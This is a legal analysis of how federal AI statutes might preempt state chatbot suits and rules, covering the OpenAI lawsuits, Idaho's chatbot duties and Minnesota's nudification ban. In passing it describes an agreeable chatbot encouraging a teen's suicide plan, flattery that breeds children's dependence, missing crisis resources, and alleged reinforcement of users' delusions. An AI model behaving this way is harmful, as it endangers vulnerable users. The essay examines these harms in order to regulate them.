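Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, relies mainly on its trade-practices statute. Its complaint of 1 June also seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, liable for failing to put safeguards in ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs have filed dozens more suits against the company. People harmed by a chatbot can also sue for negligence, alleging that a company injured them by failing to take reasonable care, or for product liability, alleging that a product's design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Judges developed most of these duties long before chatbots existed, so they are general laws too.

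Whether an injured person should call a common-law duty a safety rule depends on the federal statute. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to be agreeable, the chatbot encourages a teenager's plan to kill himself, and his parents sue. If Congress had preempted state laws "related to" a model's features but kept a safety exception, the parents would want the company's duty to count as a safety rule. Their claim would very probably fit the exception, because all parties in *Montgomery*, the trucking-broker case, agreed that a state's safety authority includes common-law duties.

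If Congress had instead set federal standards for chatbot safety and barred states from setting stricter ones, the company would agree with the parents that their claim is about safety. It would then argue that a jury may not impose a stricter safety rule than the federal one. The parents could cite *Silkwood*, in which a family kept its right to damages even though states could not regulate nuclear safety. The company would rely on *Geier*, the airbag case.

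The outcome would depend mostly on whether the regulator had deliberately left companies a choice of safeguards or had never required the one the parents wanted. Their failure-to-warn claim would be especially weak if Congress had prescribed the warning itself.

GAAIA expressly preserves common-law remedies, so a jury could find that a company had trained its model carelessly even though the state's legislature could not pass a law governing that training. The exemption may not be absolute, because the car safety statute also preserved common-law liability and Honda still won. A developer that had passed its federal audit might argue that a verdict against it conflicted with the auditor's approval. That argument would be weak in the parents' case, since the audits concern catastrophic risks and not conversations with one teenager. It would be stronger against the victims of a catastrophe,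 but they could probably still sue unless Congress or the agency had clearly meant the audit to bar such suits.

Florida has tried to keep its case against OpenAI in state court. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* notes that the state expressly disclaims any federal claim, even where it cites federal statutes as evidence of public policy. The disclaimer makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court, but the company could still raise preemption as a defense, because state judges must also apply federal law.

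### Chatbot rules that may require retraining

A state can write rules for chatbots before anyone is injured, but the general-law exemption doesn't protect those rules. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, for example, places duties on companies that operate chatbots. Bullock doubts that operators can meet every such law without retraining a model, but according to the newsletter that defended GAAIA, filters and similar measures would be enough to comply with Idaho's.

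How much an operator must change its system to comply depends on the duty. It can tell users that they are talking to a machine by putting a notice on the screen. To help users who express suicidal thoughts, it can run a separate program that looks for warning signs and displays a hotline number, although that program may miss an indirect remark. A duty not to make children emotionally dependent would be harder to meet with a separate program, because dependence can come from the warmth and flattery of thousands of individually harmless replies, and there may be no single message to catch. The operator could instruct the model to be more reserved, but if that failed, it might have to retrain the model.

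OpenAI both trains the model and runs the product, yet ChatGPT offered no crisis resource in about a quarter of the tests. This suggests the duty is difficult to meet, but it doesn't show whether better training or a better filter would solve the problem. A court would need expert evidence to decide that, and the answer could change as the technology does.

A state rule is more likely to avoid preemption if it requires a result and leaves the method to the company. A rule that chatbots must direct suicidal users to help would probably survive GAAIA, even if some companies found retraining the easiest way to comply. The state could argue that the rule does not "specifically" regulate development, because it also binds operators who rent a model and cannot retrain it. A rule that companies must *train* models to direct users to help would almost certainly be preempted. It is hard to predict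 how courts would treat a rule that is written as a required result but that nobody can meet without retraining. A court might see it as a disguised command to developers, as the Supreme Court saw California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses.

These rules would also be treated differently under a safety exception. The crisis rule is meant to prevent deaths by suicide, so it should qualify if the legislature had a genuine concern and some evidence. Emotional dependence is a psychological harm, and the trucking cases offer almost no guidance on harms of that kind. A legislature that wants to regulate emotional dependence should record any link to self-harm before voting.

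### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 targets one harmful use of AI, turning an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude. The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an intimate body part that the original photo does not show, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

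xAI, which offers an image generator called Grok Imagine, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. It argued that the law is so broad that it bans lawful images, and that it restricts speech because of its content. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists no claims outside the First Amendment. The company said that the ban could cover pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, TechSpot reports, and that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images would owe $50 billion. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that the law has many constitutional applications and that xAI had not shown that the unconstitutional ones outweigh them.

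Judge Donovan Frank refused to issue an emergency order on 31 July and denied a preliminary injunction on 4 September. His main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue after the governor signed the law on 7 May. He found that the company had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. Days later he also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

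On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended it anyway, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. The same court had been stricter about delay in February, when it let Minnesota keep enforcing a ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to seek an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have thought a three-month delay excusable or been concerned about the size of the penalties. The unexplained October order is weak evidence of how the appeal will end.

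xAI's suit also leaves open what a federal AI statute would do to the ban. Minnesota would struggle to call it a general law, because the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* describes it as a ban on AI-generated images. GAAIA would probably leave the law in place, since users make the images after a model's deployment and a company can block many of them with filters. The publisher of an open model would have a better argument, because users can delete its filters and it might be able to comply only by training the model differently. A safety exception would help less, since a court might not regard sexual humiliation as a safety matter.

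The table compares these laws and claims under the three federal statutes used for SB 53. It covers only preemption, so it leaves out the First Amendment.

| State law or claim | Safety exception | Exclusive federal authority over frontier safety | GAAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud claim: a chatbot falsely advertised as safe for children | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Negligence suit over a user's suicide | Stands | Probably stands | Stands |
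| Order under consumer law: stop developing self-improving models | Probably stands | Probably falls | Uncertain |
| Chatbots must direct suicidal users to help | Probably stands | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| Chatbots must not make children emotionally dependent | Uncertain | Probably stands | Uncertain |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Uncertain | Probably stands | Probably stands |

### Why Congress might spare child protection by name

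Congress could remove some of this doubt about child-safety laws by explicitly exempting them. The idea appears in proposals from the Senate's version of the moratorium to the July FRONTIER Act.

The main reason to exempt child safety from preemption is political. Bullock argues that it makes no sense to preempt laws with powerful supporters, such as child-safety laws. Those supporters come from both parties. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, and only one Minnesota legislator voted against the nudification ban. A sponsor who wants votes for preemption therefore has good reason to leave child safety out of it. This exemption also burdens frontier developers less than most concessions would, because many child-safety rules apply to finished products and not to the training of models.

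Protective laws that Congress did not name would be in a weaker position, because a court would probably not add to Congress's list of exceptions, as Maine found with its tobacco law. Under a broad preemption clause, an exception for child safety might save Minnesota's ban only for images of minors. The exception would not cover a rule to protect adults from chatbots that reinforce their delusions, although the October suits allege that ChatGPT did this. Adults could still sue under general laws after being harmed.

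GAAIA's preemption clause would not cover many chatbot rules, so those rules would need no exception. But an explicit exception for child safety could weaken the argument that other chatbot rules fall outside the clause. A company could say that Congress would not have exempted children's chatbot rules unless it thought the clause covered chatbot rules in general. Congress could prevent this by adding that the exception implies nothing about whether the clause covers other laws.

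A named exception would also encourage states to narrow broad laws to protect only minors, and such laws work only if companies can identify minors. In the tests that Oregon cites, accounts registered to adults did not reliably switch to teen protections even when the testers said they were 13. If a state narrowed a rule covering every user to fit the federal exception, a child on such an account might lose the rule's protection.
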